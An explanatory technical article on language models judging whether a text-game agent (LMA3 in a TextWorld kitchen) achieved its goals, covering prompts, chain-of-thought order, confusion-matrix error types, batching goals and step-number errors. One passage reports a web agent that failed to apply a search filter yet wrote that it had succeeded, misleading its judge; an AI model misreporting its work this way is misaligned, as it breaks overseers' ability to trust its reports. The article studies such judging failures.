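# Language models as judges of whether a game-playing agent achieved its goals, and what chain-of-thought reasoning does to their verdicts

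## What is judged, and why a language model does the judging

A game-playing agent is a program that repeatedly reads a game's output and picks an action. Training or evaluating such an agent requires some way to decide whether it achieved its goals. Usually the game's own code does this by keeping score. Alternatively, a large language model can read the written record of play and a list of goals, then judge whether the agent achieved each goal and, in many versions, at which step. The model may give only its answers or write out its reasoning first, and it is not obvious that writing out the reasoning makes the answers more trustworthy.

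Take a short record, invented for illustration, from a text game set in a kitchen:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open fridge | The fridge is open. There is some parsley in it. |
| 2 | take knife | You pick up the knife from the dining chair. |
| 3 | open cutlery drawer | The drawer is open. It is empty. |
| 4 | put knife in cutlery drawer | The knife is now in the drawer. |
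| 5 | close fridge | The fridge is closed. |

"Open the fridge" is easy to judge. The agent achieved it at step 1, and a line of code could confirm that. "Tidy up the kitchen" is harder. Most readers would probably say the agent achieved it, since the knife is back where it belongs, but it is unclear at which step. The knife goes into the drawer at step 4, while the fridge stays open until step 5. The drawer is never closed, so a strict reader might say the agent didn't achieve the goal. Both goals have counterparts in an experiment from *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023). "Open the fridge" was on a hand-coded list of 69 test goals, and the agent, LMA3, came up with "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" during play.

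A *trajectory* is the ordered record of an agent's actions and the observations that followed them. A *judge* is a language model prompted to decide whether a trajectory achieved a stated goal. Its *verdict* is a yes or no, with a step number if the prompt requires one. The correct number is the *completion step*, the first step at which the record so far satisfies the goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards, and the *reward function* computes those rewards from the events of play. For a yes-or-no goal, it gives a reward when the agent achieves the goal and not before. A judge whose verdicts are used to train an agent is therefore a reward function specified by a prompt.

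### What a game's own code can score

The kitchen games in this line of work run on TextWorld, a system for generating text games. The engine stores the state of the world as a collection of logical facts, such as in(apple, fridge) and open(fridge) (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, *TextWorld*, 2018). An action removes some facts and adds others, so opening the fridge replaces closed(fridge) with open(fridge). A program checks the goal "open the fridge" by looking for open(fridge) after each step.

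But the engine scores very little of what it tracks. TextWorld fixes the winning conditions when it generates a game and generally gives a reward only when the player reaches a winning state. It can also give small rewards for commands that shorten the remaining path to victory and small penalties for commands that lengthen it, but these also measure progress only on the game's original quest. For example, putting a knife away earns nothing in the cooking games of a 2018 competition. According to *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (2019), the player earns a point for obtaining or properly preparing each necessary ingredient and another for finishing the recipe.

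Colas and colleagues wrote checks for 69 goals, but LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions over 10,000 episodes, and no programmer knew in advance what they would be. Many use words that don't match any fact in the game engine. For example, it takes some common sense to decide whether a particular apple in a trash can counts as "waste food". Other goals depend on the history of play rather than its current state. A snapshot of the kitchen after step 25 may not show whether the agent has met the goal "Use the oven for the second time".

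Such goals can still be coded. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) collected playful goals that people had made up, in the form of single-player games with scores, and expressed them, including their time constraints, as programs that run on a trace of behaviour. The difficulty is that each goal needs its own program. A language model could write these programs, but it would then have to decide what "tidy" means while writing them, and a mistake there would be as much a mistake of judgement as a wrong verdict.

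Hand-written checks can also reject real successes, and the best evidence of this comes from outside games. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmarks' official rules with experts' labels on 1,302 trajectories of agents carrying out tasks on websites. The rules recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. In one case, the task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent gave the right park in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. The rules were less likely than language-model judges to pass a failed attempt, however. When the rules counted a trajectory as a success, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, while none of the twelve language-model judges in the study reached 70%.

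People could do the judging instead, but they would cost more. The LMA3 experiments made about 550,000 calls to a language model for about $4,400, and no team of annotators would read that many prompts for that amount. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes using language models and multimodal models as reward functions for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. *AgentEvolver* (2025), a system that trains agents on tasks it generates itself, uses a judge that checks whether the agent's trajectory contains the critical steps of a reference solution found during earlier exploration.

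### CookingWorld and the LMA3 loop

LMA3 stands for Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent, and "autotelic" means that the agent sets its own goals. It acts in CookingWorld, a TextWorld kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. In the standard version of the game, as *TextWorldExpress* (2022) describes it, the player gathers ingredients, cuts and cooks them following a recipe, then prepares and eats the meal. Colas and colleagues used the same kitchen but gave the agent no task. An episode lasts 25 steps. There are 143 possible actions, of which about 30 to 50 are admissible at any moment (for example, the agent cannot slice a potato before it has found a knife). Observations and commands are all text, and every episode starts from the same state and follows the same deterministic rules.

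The design builds on *relabelling*, which means identifying after the fact which goals a trajectory happened to achieve and using it as a training example for those goals. The idea comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The shot would have succeeded had the net stood further right, so a learner can use it as an example of how to hit that spot. In a toy problem where the agent must flip a row of bits to match a target, a standard learning algorithm managed rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it.

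This assumes that every goal *g* has a predicate *f_g*, which returns 1 if a state satisfies the goal and 0 if not, and that there is a mapping *m* from any state to some goal which that state satisfies. Both are trivial to define for a robot arm pushing a box, where *m* returns the box's position and *f_g* checks whether the box is within a small distance of the target. Neither exists for goals in free English. LMA3 uses a language model as its reward function, in place of *f_g*, and as its relabeller, in place of *m*. Both take the whole trajectory as input, whereas *f_g* and *m* take a single state.

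In the first episode, the agent acts at random. For the next 4,000 episodes, it draws its goals at random from those it has already discovered. After that, the language model acts as a *goal generator*. It reads the previous trajectory and up to 60 goals the agent can already reach, then proposes a new, larger goal with a sequence of two to four of those as subgoals. The *policy*, which chooses actions, is the only component without a language model. It looks up a stored action sequence for each subgoal and plays the sequences in order, sometimes cutting the last one short. It then spends any remaining steps on random actions, favoring rare ones.

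When the episode ends, the *relabeller* reads the trajectory and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, whether or not it was pursuing them, with the step at which it completed each one. Then the *reward function*, the same language model with a different prompt, judges whether the agent achieved the original goal, its subgoals and each goal the relabeller described. It checks the relabeller's descriptions because the relabeller may hallucinate, reporting things that never happened. For each description, LMA3 stores the actions up to the completion step as a way to reach the goal, keeping only the shortest sequence it has found. A wrong verdict can therefore lead the agent to practise a goal it has never reached, and a wrong step number can make the stored sequence too short or too long.

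The language model in all three roles was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in its version of March 2023, a weak judge by present standards.

### The judge's reasoning and the agent's

LMA3's prompts ask for *chain-of-thought* reasoning, which a model writes out before its answer because the prompt requests it or gives examples of it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and the model imitated them. With eight such examples, a large Google model set a new record on a test of mathematical word problems. Prompts can also draw out such reasoning without examples, as *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes. *Reasoning models*, which came later, need no such prompting because developers train them by reinforcement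 learning to produce an internal chain of thought before the final answer, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). These chains run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, and the company shows users at most a summary of them.

With gpt-3.5-turbo, the prompt determined whether the model reasoned before giving its verdict, so verdicts with and without reasoning could be compared cleanly. *Reasoning*, a page in the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists current models whose reasoning users cannot turn off, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If the prompt asks such a model for only a yes or no, the model still reasons but leaves the reasoning out of its answer, which makes the comparison less clean.

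All of that is the judge's reasoning. The judged agent may have written some of its own while it acted, and this text can end up in the record. Lù and colleagues make room for it in their definition of a web agent's trajectory:

*o*₁, (*r*₁, *a*₁), *o*₂, (*r*₂, *a*₂), …, *o*ₙ

Here *oᵢ* is an observation, *aᵢ* an action and *rᵢ* the agent's stated reason for taking it. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which audits customer-support agents, includes both the agent's reasoning and the judge's. Its step-by-step judge receives all of the agent's thoughts, tool calls and observations, and returns its own reasoning, a verdict on whether the trajectory is faulty, and the number of the step where the agent went wrong.

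An agent's account of its actions can mislead the judge. In one case from Lù and colleagues, an agent had to apply a search filter, failed several times, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and marked the trajectory a success, though no filter was in place. LMA3 avoids this mistake because its policy replays stored actions and writes nothing, so the judge sees only commands and the game's replies. Results from web agents that explain themselves therefore apply only with caution to a game like CookingWorld, and more readily to games where the player is itself a language model.

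### Kinds of error, and kinds of reliability

A yes-or-no judge can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 100 goals, of which the agent really achieved 40. The numbers are invented:

| | Verdict: achieved | Verdict: not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Really achieved** | 36 true positives | 4 false negatives | 40 |
| **Not achieved** | 12 false positives | 48 true negatives | 60 |

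A table like this is a *confusion matrix*. The *true positive rate*, or *recall*, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The *true negative rate* is the share of real failures that it recognises, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the medical names for these rates, sensitivity and specificity. *Precision* is the share of goals the judge marked as achieved that really were, here 36 of 48, or 75%.

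Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, though the other two rates need not. If the same judge evaluates 100 goals of which the agent achieved only 10, and those two rates stay the same, it recognises 9 of the 10 successes and wrongly approves 18 of the 90 failures. Its precision drops to 9 in 27, or one third. An agent that is just starting to learn fails most of the time, so most of the goals a judge approves may be failures, even if the judge did reasonably well on an equal mix of successes and failures.

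A claim that reasoning makes a judge more reliable may be about false positives or false negatives, and one can fall while the other rises. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) ran several judges on 292 web-agent trajectories, 32% of them successful. The most lenient judge, Kev-4B, recognised 88.0% of the successes with a precision of 65.3%. The text-generating judges had higher precision, between 77% and 89%, but recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. Which judge is better depends on whether a false positive does more harm than a false negative.

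When the prompt asks for a step number, a reliable judge must also correctly identify the step at which the agent achieved the goal. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has its judge mark at every step which subgoals the agent is working on and which it completes. A judge can be right that the agent completed a subgoal but name the wrong step, and a confusion matrix of yes and no verdicts would not show that error.

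Reliability in the narrow statistical sense means that the judge returns the same verdict when given the same record twice. This depends heavily on *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports from earlier studies that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Colas and colleagues ran their reward function at temperature 0. That option is disappearing, since according to AISI some current reasoning models do not accept a temperature setting at all.

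A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still be poor, for instance by approving everything. Norman and colleagues, who studied judges that compare pairs of chatbot answers, found two that almost always repeated their verdicts but markedly favoured answers because of their position. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second requirement, that a verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect what is being judged and change when a small edit does. Judges with an average score of 0.945 on the first part of this requirement scored only 0.319 on the second. A test using the kitchen record would rewrite step 4 so that the knife lands on the floor, then check whether the judge still finds the room tidy.

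## The prompt and its two answer formats

LMA3's judge consists of a prompt and some code that reads the reply. Colas and colleagues published two versions of the prompt, one with reasoning and one without, so readers can compare the two answer formats line by line.

The prompt introduces the task as an exercise. The model receives a description of a player's behaviour in a video game and a list of goals, and must determine whether the player achieved each goal and, if so, when. Three examples follow, the first two with answers. The third contains the trajectory and goals to be judged and ends where the answers should begin, so the model continues by writing them.

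Each example starts with the record of play, which shows the player's command and the game's reply at each step. Both lines carry the step number ("Action 53", "Observation 53"), so the model can read off when something happened without counting. The goals follow in quotation marks, and after them there is one answer line per goal.

The solved examples are short excerpts from the middle of longer games, steps 52 to 56 of one and 78 to 85 of another. The player walks around a house with a corridor and a pantry, and cooks an onion, a carrot and a bell pepper. LMA3's kitchen has none of these foods. Going by the 69 hand-coded test goals, its seven ingredients are three apples, two potatoes, parsley and cilantro, so an answer copied from the examples would usually be easy to spot.

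The judge ran on gpt-3.5-turbo at temperature 0, while the relabeller and the goal generator ran at 0.9. Some randomness makes the goals a model proposes more varied, but in a judge it would only add noise to the rewards.

LMA3's prompt never defines what it takes to achieve a goal, though some judge prompts do. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. Its prompt included rules, such as counting a criterion with several parts as met only if every part is met. One test also added a sentence about how much evidence to demand. The strict version told the judge to accept only what was directly observable in the answer, while the lenient version also allowed what the answer as a whole reasonably supported. A goal like "tidy up the kitchen" could pass under the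 lenient version and fail under the strict one. LMA3's prompt has no such sentence, so the model has to infer the standard from the ten goals in the solved examples.

### What the example goals show the model

Five of the ten goals get a yes and five get a no. Several are odd in ways that goals written by language models are likely to be.

"Cook an omelet" gets a no because, according to the reasoning line, the game contains no omelet and the goal is impossible. The verdict is right, but the reason is weak because five steps of play can't show what the rest of the game contains. Noting that the player didn't cook one would have been enough. The example still shows the model that the correct answer can be no even for a sensible cooking goal.

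"Achieved goal: do xx" looks like a template that a model failed to fill in, with a label left at the front. The judge's reasoning is that the phrase makes no sense, and its verdict is no. This is the safe choice in training, because a yes could add a meaningless phrase to the list of goals the agent practises.

The goal "Move north, then move south" requires both moves in that order. The player moves north at step 56, where the excerpt ends, so only the first half of the goal is done and the verdict is no. The player also falls short of "Cook a potato", because they slice a potato but don't cook it.

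"Roast two ingredients in the oven" and "cook several ingredients" both require counting, but the second doesn't give a number. In the reasoning line, "several" means at least two. Another reader might require three, so the example also sets a standard for what counts as "several".

"Cook an orange ingredient" names a category instead of an object. "Open an object" is looser still. A cupboard, a drawer and a trash can all qualify, and the answer is step 78, when the player opens the cupboard, because only the first success counts. The remaining two goals are "find a knife and cut a potato with it", which takes more than one action, and "eat a meal", which the player never does. (One reasoning line misdates an event by a step, although the verdict after it gives the right number.)

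### The same goals in both formats

In the answer-only format, a line repeats the goal and gives the verdict, as in "cook an orange ingredient. Answer: yes (step 54)." In the reasoning format, a sentence or two of explanation stands between the goal and the word "Answer". For the first solved example, the two formats compare as follows, with the reasoning shortened:

| Goal | Answer-only format | Reasoning format |
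|---|---|---|
| cook an omelet | no | The game has no omelet, so this can't be done → no |
| cook an orange ingredient | yes (step 54) | The pepper and the carrot are both orange; the carrot was cooked first, at 54 → yes (step 54) |
| move north, then move south | no | The player goes north at 56 but not south afterwards → no |
| achieved goal: do xx | no | The goal makes no sense → no |
| roast two ingredients in the oven | yes (step 55) | Onion at 53, pepper at 55, so complete only at 55 → yes (step 55) |
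| cook several ingredients | yes (step 54) | Onion at 53, carrot at 54, pepper at 55; "several" means two or more → yes (step 54) |

The only other difference is in the sentence that leads into the real answers, where the answer-only prompt has "Let's answer" instead of "Let's think step by step". The examples in both prompts have the same records, goals, verdicts and step numbers. The two prompts would therefore suit a controlled test of the judge, but Colas and colleagues also removed the reasoning from LMA3's other prompts.

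The next table tracks three of these goals through the excerpt. The prompt does not include the table's running totals, but a judge has to work out something equivalent to get the step numbers right.

| Step | What the player does | Orange ingredients cooked | Ingredients roasted in the oven | Ingredients cooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | slices the orange bell pepper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 53 | roasts the white onion in the oven | 0 | 1 | 1 |
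| 54 | fries the carrot on the stove | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 55 | roasts the orange bell pepper in the oven | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 56 | moves north to the corridor | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Cook an orange ingredient" is complete at step 54, when the player cooks the carrot and the first total reaches one. The carrot counts because carrots are orange, a fact not stated in the game. The word "orange" occurs in the record only as part of the pepper's name, so a judge that just matched words would choose step 55, when the pepper goes into the oven, or even step 52, when the player slices it. The reasoning line lists the pepper and the carrot as the two orange objects, includes the fact that the player cooked the carrot first, and uses the step number of that event.

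"Roast two ingredients in the oven" requires a total of two in the next column, which is reached at step 55. The category is easy to identify here, but it is harder to choose the event that completes the goal. The reasoning line lists the steps of both roastings and then gives the later one as the answer. It doesn't mention the carrot, which is the most likely source of a mistake because the player cooked it between the two roastings, but in a pan. The carrot does count toward "cook several ingredients", so that goal is complete one step earlier. In the answer-only format, the two verdicts are "yes (step 55)" and "yes (step 54)", with no explanation of the difference.

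A model using the answer-only format still has to make these distinctions. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, and the verdict comes immediately after "Answer:", so it must sort the objects and events before writing anything about them. In the reasoning format, it writes down intermediate results and can refer back to them. Only experiments can show whether this makes the verdicts more accurate.

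### Why the reasoning has to come first

A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on the text before it. Call the prompt *x*, the reasoning *r* and the verdict *v*. If the reasoning comes first, the model draws the two in this order:

*r* from *p*(*r* | *x*), then *v* from *p*(*v* | *x*, *r*)

If the verdict comes first, the order is reversed:

*v* from *p*(*v* | *x*), then *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*, *v*)

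In the reversed order, *r* plays no part in the choice of *v*. The model may discover while explaining itself that the carrot was cooked at step 54, but it has already written 55. An explanation written after the verdict can help a person check the judge, but it can't correct that verdict. (Reasoning models are a partial exception, since they can reason before answering in either format.)

Reasoning written before the verdict influences it and can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues compared three formats by changing the fields of a structured reply: explanation then verdict, verdict then explanation, and verdict with the explanation left empty. They tested two fairly small judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, and treated the majority view of three larger models as correct. Verdict then explanation was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. Compared with explaining first,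 it correctly identified more of the criteria that were met but fewer of those that weren't, so part of the difference was leniency. They suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then give a verdict that follows from it.

They also asked another model whether each explanation supported its verdict. In seven of the eight settings, it did so more often when the verdict came first. So a judge that reasons first doesn't always follow its own reasoning, and a reader of LMA3's output can't assume that a sound explanation comes with a sound verdict. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges of chatbot answers became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without first explaining it. Neither result comes from judging game trajectories.

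### Many goals in one call

LMA3 has the judge assess all the goals of an episode in a single call. There can be up to fifteen: the main goal, two to four subgoals and up to ten descriptions from the relabeller. Using a single call saves input tokens because the model processes the record only once. If the instruction, examples and record take up *P* tokens and each goal takes up *g*, then *n* goals need *n*(*P* + *g*) input tokens in separate calls but only *P* + *ng* in one. For example, with 3,000 shared tokens and 15 goals of 10 tokens each, separate calls would need 45,150 input tokens, while a single call would need 3,150.

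Grouping criteria into one call saves less when the criteria are long and few. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive current models as judges of essays, chatbot replies and other texts, giving them either one criterion per call or all of a text's criteria at once. Grouping cut the number of calls from 5,003 to 1,021, but cut the input only to about a third because each call was longer. The output fell by 29% to 34%, mostly because the models reasoned less. Grouping should save much more of the input in a game with a long record and goals of a few words.

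The risk is that the model's answers on earlier goals influence its verdicts on later ones. When it judges the fifth goal, its context includes its reasoning and verdicts on the first four. In the format that asks for reasoning before each verdict, the reasoning about one goal also precedes the verdicts on all later goals, even where it is irrelevant.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this effect on judges that check a response against up to ten criteria. Ideally, a criterion would get the same verdict whatever else is on the list. On medical conversations, one judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict alone and in a list for 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Chance explains little of this, because repeating the same call produced the same verdict at least 98% of the time. Verdicts also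 changed when the criteria appeared in a different order, or when the list included criteria from unrelated conversations. The effect of unrelated criteria suggests that a stray "achieved goal: do xx" could disturb the verdicts around it, in addition to needing its own verdict.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. In the same study, judging the criteria one at a time instead of all together raised the two larger judges' agreement with GPT-4.1, the outside reference, but lowered the two smaller judges' agreement with it. Zhang and colleagues found clearer harm from judging all the criteria in one call. It lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made their smaller judge more lenient, especially towards criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that compare pairs of responses, also reports that GPT-4o did worse with all the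 criteria in one call, and attributes this to earlier verdicts influencing later ones.

For LMA3, leniency is the more worrying possibility. Its solved examples are evenly split between yes and no, but in a real list, up to ten of the fifteen goals are things the relabeller has just described as achieved. If the relabeller is mostly right, the judge may write a long run of yeses before it reaches an invented goal. Judging related goals together can also help. Once the model has written that the onion was roasted at step 53 and the pepper at step 55, it has most of what it needs to judge "cook several ingredients". Colas and colleagues didn't compare judging goals together with judging them separately, so it is unknown which effect was stronger in the kitchen game.

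### From the reply to a reward

The reply has one line per goal in a fixed form, so a short program can read it. The program finds "Answer:", then reads the yes or no and, after a yes, the number in brackets. Starting from "Answer:" matters in the reasoning format because the reasoning contains many other step numbers. For example, the line for "roast two ingredients in the oven" contains step 53 before step 55, and a program that took the first number would end the agent's stored actions after only one ingredient was roasted. Each line also repeats its goal, so the program can match verdicts to goals by their wording and detect if one is missing.

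A missing verdict should not count as a no, since that would turn a formatting fault into a false negative. Rao and Callison-Burch excluded missing verdicts from their results. If a reply was readable but lacked one verdict or gave it twice, they dropped only that criterion. If the call failed or the reply was unreadable, they dropped every criterion in that call. One of their three judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lost 24 verdicts to five failed calls and two more to faults in single answers. The other two returned only complete replies.

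In LMA3, the effect of a yes verdict depends partly on where the goal came from. For example, one main goal was to serve a meal of roasted sliced yellow potato and fried diced green apple. Its subgoals were to dice and fry the green apple, slice a yellow potato, and cook the yellow potato in the oven. Verdicts on these goals show whether the agent did what it was trying to do.

Judging the main goal and its subgoals separately is useful because, in this example, an agent could complete every subgoal and still not have served a meal. The agent may also fail at a subgoal it has completed before. A stored sequence of actions that worked from the starting state of the kitchen may fail after another sequence has moved the knife or cut up the apple.

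The other goals on the list are the relabeller's descriptions. If the judge answers yes, the description can serve as a training example, with a positive reward on the last action of the stored sequence. The judge is meant to answer no when the relabeller has invented an achievement.

### How much the double check can catch

The reward function can check the relabeller's claims, even though both run on the same model and read the same record, because their prompts differ. The relabeller has to list "the most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" that the player achieved. This wording presupposes that the player achieved some, and requesting impressive goals invites exaggeration. The reward function has to decide whether the player achieved a specific goal, and "no" is an ordinary answer.

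The two prompts also use reasoning differently. The relabeller writes one paragraph about the whole episode and then lists its goals. The judge writes separate reasoning for each goal, so it has to find evidence for that goal. It receives the goals as plain phrases, with no indication of which came from the relabeller. It also doesn't see the relabeller's step numbers, so it has to work out for itself when each goal was achieved.

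How many invented goals this check catches depends on whether the judge and the relabeller make the same mistakes. Suppose two of the ten goals the relabeller lists are invented. If the judge wrongly approves one invented goal in ten, regardless of why the relabeller invented it, an average of 0.2 invented goals will survive. If the judge instead repeats the relabeller's misreading of the record half the time, an average of one will survive.

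Other research suggests that shared mistakes are common. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with Jev, a commercial model with a different design that writes no text and only returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three vendors also made those errors. The figure doesn't transfer to LMA3, because most of these judgements were ratings on a scale rather than yes-or-no answers about events in a record. But if models with such different designs make the same errors, a single model's answers to two prompts are unlikely to have independent errors.

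Colas and colleagues don't report how many descriptions the check rejected. One of their example goals, "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish", looks like an invention that the check missed. The 69 test goals mention only red and yellow potatoes, and together they name exactly seven ingredients, the number the kitchen is supposed to have. Perhaps "types" meant different ways of cutting a potato, or something else. If not, the relabeller described something impossible and the judge approved it, even though the judge's prompt included the omelet example.

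The check can remove an invented achievement but can't add one that the relabeller left out, because the judge evaluates only the goals on the list. Colas and colleagues found that LMA3 agents sometimes reached one of the 69 test goals without the relabeller listing it. When a hand-coded relabeller searched the action sequences that trained agents had stored, the success rate on those goals rose to 98%.

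### What the calls cost

The LMA3 experiments (Colas and colleagues, Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, 2023) made about 550,000 calls, averaging about 4,000 tokens each. At OpenAI's 2023 price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, each call cost about 0.8 cents. The total of about $4,400 covers the relabeller and the goal generator as well as the judge.

A single run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240. That would pay for 30,000 calls, or three per episode, which is consistent with one call for each of the model's three roles. If so, judging cost about $80 per run. If LMA3 had made a separate call for each of fifteen goals, judging alone could have cost up to $1,200.

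Even with grouped goals, expense limited the choice of agent. This is partly why LMA3 stores and replays action sequences, since this kind of learner needs few episodes. Colas and colleagues estimated that training a large neural network to play well in complex environments would take about a million episodes and cost about $22,400 per run. They suggested using cheaper models, or distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the large model's verdicts for a particular environment.

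## Finding the step at which a goal was achieved

LMA3 keeps only the part of a trajectory that leads up to an achievement, so the language model must correctly judge both whether the goal was achieved and at which step.

Let *τ*₀:ₜ be the record from step 0 to step *t*, and let *F_g* return 1 for a record that satisfies the goal *g* and 0 for one that doesn't. The completion step is the smallest *t* that works:

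*t_g* = min { *t* : *F_g*(*τ*₀:ₜ) = 1 }

If no *t* works, the verdict should be no. How to find *t_g* depends on the goal. The second excerpt in LMA3's prompts gives some variety:

| Step | Command | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | open cupboard | It is empty. |
| 79 | open kitchen drawer | It contains a knife and a fork. |
| 80 | take knife | The player picks up the knife. |
| 81 | open trash can | It contains an apple. |
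| 82 | move east | The player is in the pantry. |
| 83 | move west | The player is back in the kitchen. |
| 84 | take yellow potato | The player takes the potato. |
| 85 | slice potato | The player cuts it in slices. |

The goals below all come from LMA3's prompts. The conjunction belongs to the other excerpt, where the player cooks an onion, a carrot and a bell pepper.

| Kind of goal | Example | What completes it | Step |
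|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | cut a yellow potato | slicing the potato | 85 |
| Category | open an object | opening the cupboard | 78 |
| Count | open three containers | opening the trash can, the third container | 81 |
| Ordered sequence | leave and come back to the kitchen | returning from the pantry | 83 |
| Conjunction | roast an onion and a bell pepper and fry carrots | roasting the pepper, the last of the three | 55 |
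| Discovery | find the pantry | the reply that describes the pantry | 82 |

A goal that requires several events is achieved at the step when the last remaining event is completed. A goal that joins alternatives with "or", such as LMA3's "put a potato red or yellow in the kitchen cupboard", is achieved when the first of them is completed. Goals that involve counting need a rule for repeats. Opening the same drawer three times shouldn't count as opening three containers, but "use the oven for the second time" requires a repeat.

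When a goal is an ordered sequence of events, the judge has to find the first event and then look for the second one after it. If the second event happened only before the first, the agent hasn't achieved the goal, even though both events are in the record.

Whether a goal of discovering something is complete depends more on the game's reply than on the player's command. "Find out whether the keyholder has something on it" is complete when the player walks into the corridor and the description mentions an empty key holder, even though the answer is "nothing". It is less clear what counts as finding a room. In LMA3's examples, the player finds the laundry room by seeing it through an open door.

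The definition works poorly for goals about the final state. One of LMA3's goals was "refrigerate the yellow apple". Suppose the agent puts the apple in the fridge at step 10 and takes it out at step 15. If the goal is an action, the agent completed it at step 10. If the goal is for the apple to end up in the fridge, the agent failed, and it is misleading to ask when it first succeeded. For goals of this second kind, the judge should check whether the condition holds at the last step. If a step number is still necessary, it should be the start of the final unbroken stretch during which the condition holds. The definition works even less well for goals of avoidance, because an agent satisfies "don't use the oven" at step 0, before it has done anything.

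### What a wrong step number does in LMA3

For the goal "cut a yellow potato", LMA3 stores the actions up to the stated step. If that step is 85, which is correct, the stored sequence ends with the player slicing the potato. If it is 84, the sequence ends when the player picks up the potato, and replaying it will never cut the potato because the game is deterministic. If it is 87, the sequence cuts the potato but then includes two useless actions, which leave fewer steps for the other subgoals in a 25-step episode. These actions can also interfere with the next subgoal, for instance by putting down a knife it requires.

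Dating a success too early is harder to correct than dating it too late, because LMA3 keeps only the shortest action sequence for each goal. If a late date makes the stored sequence too long, a later success with an accurate date can replace it. But an early date can leave a sequence shorter than any that achieves the goal. If cutting the potato takes at least six actions and LMA3 has stored five that don't cut it, no correct sequence will replace them. The published method has no rule for deleting a sequence that fails on replay. The error affects only one wording of the goal, since LMA3 would store "slice the yellow potato" separately.

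The reward function's double check doesn't prevent this error. The judge reads the whole episode, in which the player does cut the potato, so yes is the right verdict. Its verdict would reveal the error only if it also read the shortened record, where the potato is still whole. Comparing the judge's step number with the relabeller's would take less computation. Colas and colleagues describe shortening the record as part of relabelling, which suggests that LMA3 uses the relabeller's number, and the relabeller runs at the higher temperature.

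Cutting a trajectory short can help with end conditions. If LMA3 cuts the apple trajectory at step 10, it gets a sequence that leaves the apple in the fridge, even though the original episode didn't end that way. However, the agent then spends the rest of the new episode on other subgoals or random actions, which may take the apple out again.

### Errors in LMA3's own examples

The solved examples in the prompts show the model how to identify the step at which a goal was achieved, and some of these examples are wrong. The relabeller has two sets of example answers for the same two excerpts. One set has eleven simple goals, and the other has ten more elaborate ones meant to encourage creative descriptions. Five of the 21 answers don't match the record. The table shows these five, followed by two cases where only the reasoning is wrong.

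| Goal | Step in the record | Step in the reasoning | Step in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| roast a white onion | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| cut a yellow potato | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| find a knife and use it to cut a potato | 85 | 85 | 84 |
| find the pantry | 82 | 84 | 84 |
| cook an onion first then cut a bell pepper | not achieved | 55 | 55 |
| use the oven for the second time | 55 | 54 | 55 |
| find a knife and cut a potato with it (judge's prompt) | 85 | 84, then 85 | 85 |

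The most serious error is on the onion goal in the fifth row. The player slices the pepper at step 52 and cooks the onion at step 53, which is the wrong order. At step 55 the player roasts the pepper, which doesn't count as cutting. The correct response would have left this goal off the list.

In the other wrong answers, the player achieved the goal and only the step is wrong. Two are one step too early, which is more harmful than being late. Several places give step 84 for the potato, perhaps because someone renumbered the record after writing the examples. All five yes answers in the judge's own prompt give the right step.

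The model's reasoning and its final answer sometimes give different steps, and either can be the correct one. For the onion, the reasoning gives the right step and the answer gives a wrong one, while for the oven only the answer is right. For the pantry, both give the same wrong step, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. A program that reads only the answers would miss correct steps that appear only in the reasoning.

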